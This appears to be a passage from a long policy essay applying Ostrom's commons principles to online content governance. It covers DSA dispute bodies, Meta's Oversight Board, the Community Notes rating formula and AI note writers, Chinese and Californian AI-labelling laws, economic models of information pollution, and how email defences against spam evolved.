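Most disputes over posts begin with the platform that made the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms of all sizes since February 2024, gives users a right to appeal to the platform itself. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that users had contested 165 million decisions this way and that the platforms reversed about 30 percent, or nearly 50 million. These reversals show that an easy appeal is worth having, though the 30 percent rate can't be applied to all moderation, since people mostly contest decisions they think are mistaken.

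Users who lose can go to an independent out-of-court body. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine certified bodies. The law requires them to be impartial and to charge users little or nothing, and the platform normally pays the fee even when it wins. This comes close to meeting the low-cost part of Ostrom's sixth principle. But the bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms, which only have to take part in good faith.

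These bodies handle very few cases. By Pingen's count, they reviewed just over 1,800, and by the Commission's count, they overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed. If users lost about 115 million appeals to the platforms, the bodies reviewed about one in every 64,000. The 1,800 is probably too low for the full two years, because a single body, Appeals Centre Europe, found that more than 3,300 disputes fell within its remit between November 2024 and August 2025. Even if the true figure were 50 times higher, the bodies would have reviewed fewer than one in 1,000 lost appeals.

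The Appeals Centre also depends on the platforms for its evidence. It says platforms fail to supply the content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, and that progress on other cases has plateaued. In October 2025 it criticised YouTube in particular for a lack of cooperation, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). The Centre has an interest in the matter, but it can't decide whether a video broke the rules without seeing it.

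Meta's Oversight Board has more authority but hears fewer cases. Meta set it up and pays for it through a trust. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. One case concerned an AI-generated video of damaged buildings in Haifa, posted during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Users reported the video, but Meta left it up without a label. The Board took up the case in November 2025 and overturned Meta's decision in March 2026, about nine months after the war, whereas the Water Court sits every week.

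The case was more useful as a way of changing the rules. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Oversight Board asked Meta to write a separate standard for AI-generated content and to apply its "High Risk" label far more often. Meta said it would make the changes when technically possible, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In December, Meta extended its labelling requirement to realistic images. This is in the spirit of the Board's advice but doesn't show that the Board caused the change.

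Two later decisions exposed gaps in Meta's rules. In June 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove a sexualised deepfake from Instagram. According to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026), the Board objected that private people have to find and report such videos of themselves. In September the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up an AI video of a female campaigner. Meta had found no violation because its bullying policy didn't cover invented conduct.

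Outsiders can comment on the Board's cases. In a case about an AI video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, EFCSN (2026), a European network of fact-checkers, argued that Meta should label any item with a reasonable risk of misleading many people, not only those with a "particularly high risk". The election in which the video circulated was already over, so the comment could help with the next election, but the process came too late to help voters who had believed the video that spring.

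### How a Community Note gets published

On X, volunteer users write short notes correcting posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The system counts a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings through the formula

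rating = *μ* + *a* + *h* + *v* × *w*

where *μ* is the average rating of all notes, *a* is how generous this rater usually is, *h* is the note's helpfulness, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *w* is the note's slant. Nobody tells the system a rater's politics. It works out *v* from past ratings, so people who tend to rate alike get similar values. The product *v* × *w* absorbs the approval that viewpoint can explain, and *h* is what remains. A note appears when *h* reaches about 0.4.

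Suppose *μ* is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Ninety raters on one side find a note helpful and ten on the other side do not. Its average rating is 0.9, but the formula has to satisfy both 1 = 0.2 + *h* + *w* and 0 = 0.2 + *h* − *w*. That gives *w* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.3, so the note stays hidden. Another note averages only 0.7, but it does so on both sides. Its *w* is 0 and its *h* is 0.5, so it appears. Adding more raters from the first side wouldn't save the first note. (The live system also pulls the score towards zero when a note has few ratings, and it applies further filters.)

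The rule makes it hard for one camp to take over the notes, even if that camp is the majority of X's users. But when one side rejects a plain fact, a correct note about it may never appear. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), from a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, calls this a "paradox of consensus" and reports that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished.

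Notes also arrive late. ISD found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10 percent of the false, widely shared posts it sampled had a visible note. But a study described in Columbia Journalism Review found that posts with a note got fewer reposts and likes, and that the effect was larger the sooner the note appeared.

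If a post gets half of its remaining views every five hours and a note halves the views still to come, a note added after five hours prevents 25 percent of all views. A note added after 15 hours prevents about 6 percent, because only an eighth of the views remain.

### Eight accounts and half the notes

AI could shorten the delay. In July 2025, X began letting people use automated programs to submit notes, though human volunteers still decide which ones to publish. According to Indicator, AI accounts wrote about 11 percent of the published notes in December 2025 and about 18 percent in early January. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of them.

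These notes seem to be at least as good as human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X’s Community Notes Platform* covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and finds that the AI writers did better. But Columbia Journalism Review reports that, among notes that received a verdict, raters found AI notes helpful about as often as human ones, with large differences between individual AI writers. Either result gives X good reason to keep the AI notes. However, raters judge whether a note is helpful, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true, and a program that submits thousands of notes can learn what raters like.

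The more lasting risk is that volunteers will leave. Indicator reports that the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after X introduced its chatbot Grok, although the researchers who measured the decline could not show that Grok caused it. If people leave, AI accounts can replace the writers but not the raters, and the formula needs raters from both sides. Each extra note also takes some of the raters' time, so more notes could mean a longer wait for a verdict on each one.

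Another study tested whether publication keeps people involved by comparing contributors whose first note scored just above the publication threshold of 0.4 with those whose first note scored just below it. The two groups' notes were probably about equally good. Publication made a contributor 5 percent more likely to write again, according to Indicator. So if AI notes crowd newcomers out of publication, the programme would lose only about one in twenty of the newcomers who would otherwise have written again, counting this effect alone.

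Community Notes meets Ostrom's monitoring principle better than the other three arrangements, because the monitors are users and X publishes the code and ratings for anyone to check. It does much worse on her principle that people affected by the rules should be able to help change them. X decides who may write notes, what threshold a note must meet to be shown and whether the programme continues. The volunteers had no vote on admitting AI writers, which now produce half of the notes readers see.

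### China, California and the gaps between the layers

Unlike Valencia's canal communities and their court, the arrangements described here mostly operate side by side.

If Instagram mistakes a Lisbon photographer's genuine picture for AI and reduces its reach, the photographer can ask Instagram for a review and can also appeal to the Oversight Board, which takes few cases. The Digital Services Act allows an outside appeal when a platform limits a post's visibility. But Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that in the year to March 2026 the Centre took disputes about removed content, suspended accounts and harmful posts left up, but not about lost reach. A photographer in São Paulo has no rights under the Act. If a faulty provenance record caused the mistake, none of these bodies can correct the record, and the C2PA has no procedure for either photographer.

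Article 50 also does not require platforms to check their users' uploads for marks. Indicator's audits showed how many marked pictures go unlabeled as a result.

Since 1 September 2025, rules from four Chinese government agencies have required AI services to put visible labels on content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find it. If there is none but the uploader declares AI use, the platform must say the item may be AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it must say it suspects the item is AI-generated. App stores must check that the apps they offer comply.

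One authority designed the whole chain, so its parts fit together better than Europe's do. But people outside the agencies had only a month to comment on the draft, and the rules don't let communities choose their own. The rules also reduce privacy. Users can request a copy without the visible label, but the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. This would worry anyone using AI to hide the faces of witnesses in a video that embarrasses the authorities.

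California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, requires the largest AI services to offer the public a free detection tool for images, video and audio, though not for text. From January 2027, large platforms will have to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, which in practice mostly means the C2PA's, and show users what they find. The law therefore gives public force to a private standard, much as the Spanish state recognises the judgments of the Water Court. The difference is that Californians do not elect any of the C2PA's 11 steering members, and nine of those members can change what Californians see about a picture.

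Even good national systems leave gaps at their borders. A video made with a Chinese app carries a hidden label in the Chinese format. If someone posts it on Instagram, the label helps only if Meta has chosen to read that format. Likewise, when someone copies a video from X to TikTok, its Community Note stays on X.

Makridis and Ammons (2025), in *Governing the large language model commons*, draw on Ostrom to propose a system that doesn't depend on any single country or platform. Creators would record ownership of their work on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Automatic contracts would collect payments for AI training, and independent arbitrators would settle disputes cheaply. This could work for new pictures or articles with a known owner. But a ledger records who registered a work, which isn't always the person who made it, and a Wikipedia article can have thousands of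 authors and no single owner. The system also wouldn't help a reader challenge a false label, because the reader owns nothing in the dispute.

The lack of formal ties between governing bodies may matter less than users' lack of a vote on the rules. In the 2010 review of commons cases, nested layers of governance had the weakest link with success. Wikipedia's editors write their own rules, remove bad text and argue about it in public, with hardly any formal tie to the bodies above them. On the commercial platforms, users can rate, report and appeal, but the companies set the rules.

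## Where the commons model fails and what rival models offer

Ostrom's principles explain what is wrong with a platform whose users have no vote on its rules, but giving them a vote might not be enough to fix it. The farmers in Ostrom's cases knew each other, wanted their canals to last, and could see how much water was left. People who share the information environment often have none of these advantages, so several critics think other models fit it better.

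### Pollution from outside

Someone who floods a website with AI text pollutes a resource that they may never use. Ostrom drew her design principles from cases of overuse, so they might not work against pollution.

Zhou and Ianchenko (2026), in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, examined this objection through two "negative commons", shared stocks of something nobody wants. The first is faulty code in Linux, the free operating system, and the second is electronic waste, which 191 countries try to control through a treaty, the Basel Convention.

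Every proposed change to the core of Linux needs approval from a maintainer, usually an experienced developer whom the community has chosen. The researchers read 53 email threads from 2025 in which a maintainer had rejected a change. In 22, the maintainer suggested how to fix it. In 12, the rejection had to do with the contributor, usually someone with a record of bad work. The researchers found all eight of Ostrom's principles in the way Linux operates.

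The Basel Convention meets few of them. Exporters avoid its rules by calling broken equipment "used goods", more than half the member countries failed to report proper statistics in 2013, and the convention has nobody to enforce it. The informal workers who dismantle most of the waste have no say in it.

Two cases can't prove much, and Zhou and Ianchenko didn't measure how many bugs or how much waste either system prevents. The result may also have a simpler explanation, that Linux can reject contributions while the waste trade has no equivalent check. Wikipedia, arXiv and curl can refuse or remove what outsiders send them, so Ostrom's principles can work there against pollution. The open web is more like the waste trade. It has a similar dispute over definitions, because people disagree about when a text that AI has "polished" becomes AI-written.

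### Strangers and saboteurs

Ostrom found that cooperation mostly fails among people who don't know each other and can't communicate. On large platforms, people can also easily replace a sanctioned account. Scholars of open commons reply that a resource doesn't need a list of members if the benefit of openness is greater than the harm from congestion and pollution. Botero Arcila accepts this for most information but argues that governments would have reason to intervene if AI content made the harm greater than the benefit.

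Saboteurs are a harder problem. A herder who overgrazes the pasture eventually loses it too, but a propagandist may gain from readers' confusion. Small first penalties work on people who want to stay in good standing, which a propagandist doesn't care about.

Communities exclude rule-breakers they can't persuade to stop. In 2021, Linux's leaders found that researchers at the University of Minnesota had deliberately submitted faulty code. They banned everyone with a university email address and decided to undo the university's earlier contributions. The penalty hit many innocent people, but it worked because the university valued its reputation and so had a reason to control its researchers. Exclusion would probably have less effect on the Pravda network, whose operators can register another website.

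### No water gauge

Valencia's farmers can judge the state of the river by looking at it, but nobody has an agreed way to tell how healthy the information environment is. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) proposes an Information Pollution Index that combines the share of attention that goes to low-quality content, the resulting economic loss, the decline in trust, and how far AI generators are ahead of detectors.

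The researchers tested the index in a computer simulation, where it had a strong negative correlation with social welfare (−0.84). But definitions of welfare and low-quality content are built into the simulation, and those are what people disagree about. The results also show how a single index can mislead. When the researchers made it easier for readers to check facts, welfare rose and the index improved, but trust fell from 0.31 to 0.24. The policy with the highest welfare didn't have the best index.

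Malhotra (2026), in *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, treats trust itself as the shared stock, and acknowledges that the step from fisheries to trust is the paper's own analogy. Trust *T* runs from 0 to 1 and changes at the rate

*α* · *g* · (1 − *T*) − *β* · *m* · *T*

where *g* and *m* are the attention people pay to credible and to misleading content, *α* is how strongly the first repairs trust and *β* is how strongly the second harms it. Suppose attention stays evenly divided. Trust then settles at 50 percent if repair and harm are equally strong, but at 25 percent if harm is three times as strong. Measuring attention alone therefore can't show how trust will change, and nobody has good measurements of *α* and *β*.

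The objection is weaker for a community with a definite purpose. Wiki Education could count how many flagged articles contained claims that their sources didn't support. That figure covers only a small part of Wikipedia, but it was enough to act on.

### Polluters who write the rules

Companies with generative AI tools hold most of the C2PA's steering seats, and platforms earn money from the content they police. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, observes that technology companies designed the C2PA standard to solve their own problems and that lawmakers are now building it into law. Zhou and Ianchenko describe how industry control went wrong in the South African waste trade, where manufacturers who distrusted a joint body set up their own. The manufacturers' body shut out other interested groups, and the reform stalled.

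Such arrangements violate Ostrom's third principle, so this is partly a criticism of the companies rather than the commons model. But the principle gives no method for taking power away from them. Garrido-Merchán calls Ostrom's framework "a diagnostic scaffold rather than a predictive theory". Williams (2025), in *Generative AI’s Other Environmental Problem*, looks to American environmental law for stronger tools. Under this proposal, Congress would give one agency authority over generative AI, let states keep their own rules, and allow members of the public to sue violators. These lawsuits would give users some power that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, but only in a country whose legislature is willing to act.

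### What limits on speech cost

Keeping a cow at home leaves more grass for the other herders, but a writer who keeps quiet may deprive readers of evidence they needed, which is the loss Joshi worried about. Zhang and Zhang favour economic controls on information pollution but accept that these could lead to censorship or discriminatory enforcement.

A rule can silence people without banning anything. In a hypothetical scenario from a WITNESS report, retold by Masnick, a documentary maker installs editing software that by default attaches her account details to every file she exports. She films managers confronting workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file includes her name. WITNESS also points out that a government could, without any change to the C2PA standard, require journalists to register before their work can carry credentials.

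Limits on conduct have fewer drawbacks than limits on content because a rule against sending a million messages a day, or against using someone else's name, doesn't require an official to decide what is true. Scale also matters, since someone Wikipedia bans can publish the same text elsewhere, while a national law leaves fewer alternatives.

### Taxing pollution

Economists usually recommend making polluters pay for the damage they do to others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the pollution of shared information environments among AI's harms to society. Outsiders pose no difficulty for this approach, because a polluter can pay without belonging to any community.

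In Zhang and Zhang's model, cheaper AI could make pollution worse. They assume that AI can replace people in producing low-quality content but only assist them in producing high-quality content, so a fall in the price of AI cuts the cost of low-quality content by a larger proportion. Their ideal tax on each low-quality item equals the direct harm to readers that gets past moderation plus the item's damage to trust. In their simulation, a rough version of this tax cut the polluted share of attention from 77 to 66 percent but raised welfare by less than 1 percent, while a combination of measures raised welfare by 2.3 percent.

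Setting the right tax would be difficult because the tax office would have to know how useful each item is. In the earlier posting example, a poster earns 1 from an item that takes readers 5 worth of time to check. A tax of 5 would prevent the post, which is good if the item is useless. But if readers would have got 10 worth of use from it, the tax prevents a net gain of 6.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes a simpler proposal, a "token tax" on the text that AI companies sell. The tax would be the same for a translated medical leaflet as for a spam page of the same length, and it would have to be huge to deter spam. If an item costs 0.01 to generate and earns 1, a tax of 1,000 percent still leaves the poster a profit of 0.89.

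The right tax rate also depends on how harm grows with volume. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) uses a formula in which each extra item makes searching harder, but by less than the one before. In that case the rate should fall as volume grows, and when volume is already large, a tenfold increase should cut the rate to about a tenth. If each extra item instead does more harm than the one before, the rate should rise. Nobody has established which pattern holds.

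Liability doesn't require setting a rate in advance, because a court assesses the harm afterwards. It suits fraud and defamation, which involve a false statement and an identifiable victim. It does little about a million dull pages that each waste a minute of a reader's time, or about polluters who can't be found.

### Paying for public goods

The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet start from a different problem, that markets supply too little news and fact-checking because both are public goods. Readers pass on for free what they learn from the news, and its producers earn only part of what it is worth.

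In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (2025), producers earn money from visits and can publish true reports or cheaper false ones. Let *ω* be the share of readers who can tell them apart, and *θ* the cost of a false report relative to a true one. If both groups of readers value news equally, the condition for an honest market reduces to

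*ω* + *θ* > 1

Below that point, the share of new reports that are false is

1 − [*ωθ* / ((1 − *ω*)(1 − *θ*))]^(1/(1 − *σ*))

where *σ* measures how much more time readers spend when there is more news. The economists set it at 0.5 when drawing their graphs. Suppose 60 percent of readers can spot a false report. If one costs half as much as a true report, nobody publishes any. If AI brings the cost down to 30 percent, about 59 percent of new reports are false.

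Dolezal and colleagues found no such jump on new websites, possibly because many AI-written pages belong to small businesses, which have little to gain from lying about the news.

The model also covers producers who lose visits because people read an AI summary instead. With the parameter values used for the paper's graphs, the long-run stock of true information falls by about 19 percent if the share of reading time that goes through AI intermediaries rises from 20 to 40 percent. If the share rises just above 50 percent, the stock falls to zero, because new information is very expensive to produce when little is already known. The economists chose these values to illustrate the model, so the results aren't forecasts.

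The usual remedy for an undersupplied public good is public money. *Global information crisis poses dire threat to economic prosperity, human progress*, an open letter by eleven leading economists published by Twentytwo13, calls on governments to uphold public interest media. Two of the signatories are Nobel laureates. Stiglitz also told Fortune (2026) that he wants AI companies to pay for the journalism they collect.

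Public money could pay for work that neither a tax on AI spam nor a ban on it would produce, such as a reporter attending a council meeting. But reporters also cover governments, and a ministry that pays a newspaper can threaten to withdraw the money. Funding good reports also doesn't reduce the number of bad ones that volunteers have to check.

### A market for lemons

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", American slang for bad used cars, explains how good sellers leave a market when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose a careful report costs 4 to produce and is worth 6 to a reader, while a careless one costs almost nothing and is worth 1. Readers who can't tell them apart pay the average value. If 80 percent of reports are careful, the average is 5 and careful writers make a profit. They lose money once the careful share falls below 60 percent. If AI adds enough careless reports to cut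 that share to half, the average is 3.5, so careful writers stop, and readers then pay 1 and get only careless reports.

The lemons model explains something the commons model leaves out: good producers may leave even though nobody has attacked them or used up anything they need. It fits medical advice and news better than music, because mistakes in those fields have consequences. Music resembles a lemons market in that listeners have trouble telling what they are getting. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) reports that more than a third of the tracks uploaded daily to one large streaming service are fully AI-generated, and that 97 percent of listeners in a blind test in eight countries couldn't tell AI music from human music. But a listener who never notices a difference may have lost nothing, unless they care who made the song, whereas someone who buys a bad car finds out when it breaks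 down.

The remedies are reliable information about quality and sellers with a reputation to lose. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) models a market for AI tools in which full disclosure of quality solves the problem. A "made with AI" label, however, describes a text's origin, not its quality. Reputation may help more. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a field experiment in which concern about AI misinformation lowered trust in news overall but increased demand for the most trusted sources. That helps established newspapers, but a new one would have to earn its reputation among readers who trust less than before.

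### Private clubs

A club lets in only people who pay or prove who they are. Ostrom classifies it as a toll good, like a theatre. *A Knowledge Producer's View on the Knowledge Commons* (2024) supports a version of this for knowledge, in which strictly regulated groups share with one another, and compares it to international airspace, where only trained pilots may fly.

The club model best explains why many people have already moved to subscription newsletters, company wikis and private chat groups. A club can identify its members, so losing membership is a real penalty. It can also split the cost of checking content among them. If checking costs 50,000 dollars a month, each member pays 5 dollars in a club of 10,000 and 5 cents in a club of a million.

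By the same arithmetic, clubs are wasteful, because they turn away anyone who can't pay even though one more reader costs almost nothing. Clubs are also a form of enclosure. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) attributes the end of the English commons to enclosure and concludes that "they were stolen". People outside the clubs are left with whatever remains free, which will be worse than before if the best writers have joined clubs.

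| Model | What it explains better than the commons model | Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | Damage by outsiders who never use the resource | Tax or liability | Measuring the harm and finding the polluter |
| Public goods | Why too few people report and check facts | Public funding, or payment by AI companies | Funders can influence what they fund |
| Lemons | Why good producers leave | Reliable information about quality, reputation | Newcomers have no reputation |
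| Clubs | Why people move to private spaces | Paid or verified entry | Shuts out people who could read at almost no extra cost |

### How email survived spam

Email faced much the same problem decades before chatbots. Sending another message costs almost nothing, but it takes up the recipients' time. Proposals to charge a small fee per message, in effect a pollution tax, never caught on. Laws against spam exist, but many spammers hide or live abroad. The defences against spam came mostly from the people and companies who receive the mail.

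Spam still made up 44.99 percent of global email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026), which used data from its own products. Little of it seems to reach people's inboxes. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. If that held for all email, about 1 in 1,200 delivered messages would be spam (0.045 for every 55 legitimate ones). The true figure is probably higher, since a provider can't count spam that neither its filters nor its users notice, and other providers may filter less well.

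One defence against spam is the shared blocklist. Organisations such as Spamhaus publish lists of network addresses and domains (the part of an email address after the @ sign) that they have caught sending spam. When a computer tries to deliver a message, the receiving server looks up that computer's address on the list and can refuse the message. Each server's owner decides whether to use the list.

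Spammers avoided blocklists partly by sending mail in other people's names, and three authentication methods make this harder:

- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message, and the owner publishes the public key for checking the signature.
- With DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the receiver checks that the domain that passed either test matches the one in the "From" line. The owner also says what to do with messages that fail and can ask for reports on them, as the IETF's DMARC standard explains.

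Suppose a fraudster sends a message that appears to come from a bank. The message also has a hidden return address, which the fraudster sets to a domain of his own. SPF checks the return address, so the message passes. DMARC compares that domain with the bank's, and the message fails because they differ. If the bank has asked receivers to reject such messages, they can do so.

The fraudster can still register a new domain that resembles the bank's and pass all three tests. Like a C2PA signature, authentication shows who vouches for a message, not whether the message is honest. But it lets receivers judge each domain by its own record, and it stops spammers from using the bank's record.

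Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate them and make it easy to unsubscribe. Google's *Email sender guidelines* also require a reported spam rate below 0.30 percent, which is about 15 complaints per 5,000 messages. From November 2025, Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* warned of temporary and permanent rejections. According to EmailKarma's *Gmail updates sender requirements and bounce codes*, Gmail first slows or delays a sender's mail, then rejects it permanently if the problems continue.

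These defences match some of Ostrom's principles closely and others hardly at all:

| Principle | Equivalent in email |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Authentication ties each message to a domain, though anyone can register one |
| Rules that suit conditions | Stricter duties for bulk senders |
| Users can change the rules | Open working groups write the authentication standards, but providers set their own thresholds |
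| Monitoring | Recipients report spam, and domain owners receive reports on mail sent in their name |
| Graduated sanctions | Delays first, then rejection |
| Dispute settlement | Weak, because the provider that rejected the mail also hears the complaint |
| Right to organise | Anyone may run a mail server and choose its blocklists |
| Nested layers | Domain owners, mail providers and the IETF |

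Email also has a simple answer to the measurement problem. Gmail counts how many recipients said they didn't want a message, so it doesn't have to decide whether the message is true or who wrote it. The same count would work less well for AI content in a social media feed, because people often enjoy and share false stories.

### A few gatekeepers

DMARC is an open standard, and *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the IETF moved an updated version onto its formal standards track in May 2026. But businesses adopt it because of rules set by the companies that hold their customers' inboxes. DMARCguard reports that Google and two other big mailbox providers now enforce thresholds for senders. It estimates that about 58 percent of the domains that publish a DMARC policy ask receivers to take no action when a message fails the check. Many owners have evidently done just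 enough to get their mail delivered.

A charity that runs its own mail server can choose its own software, rules and blocklists. But if Gmail rejects its newsletter, it has to satisfy Google, because it can't expect its supporters to change their email provider. Recipients have a little more power because they can leave Gmail, but they lose their address unless they own their domain.
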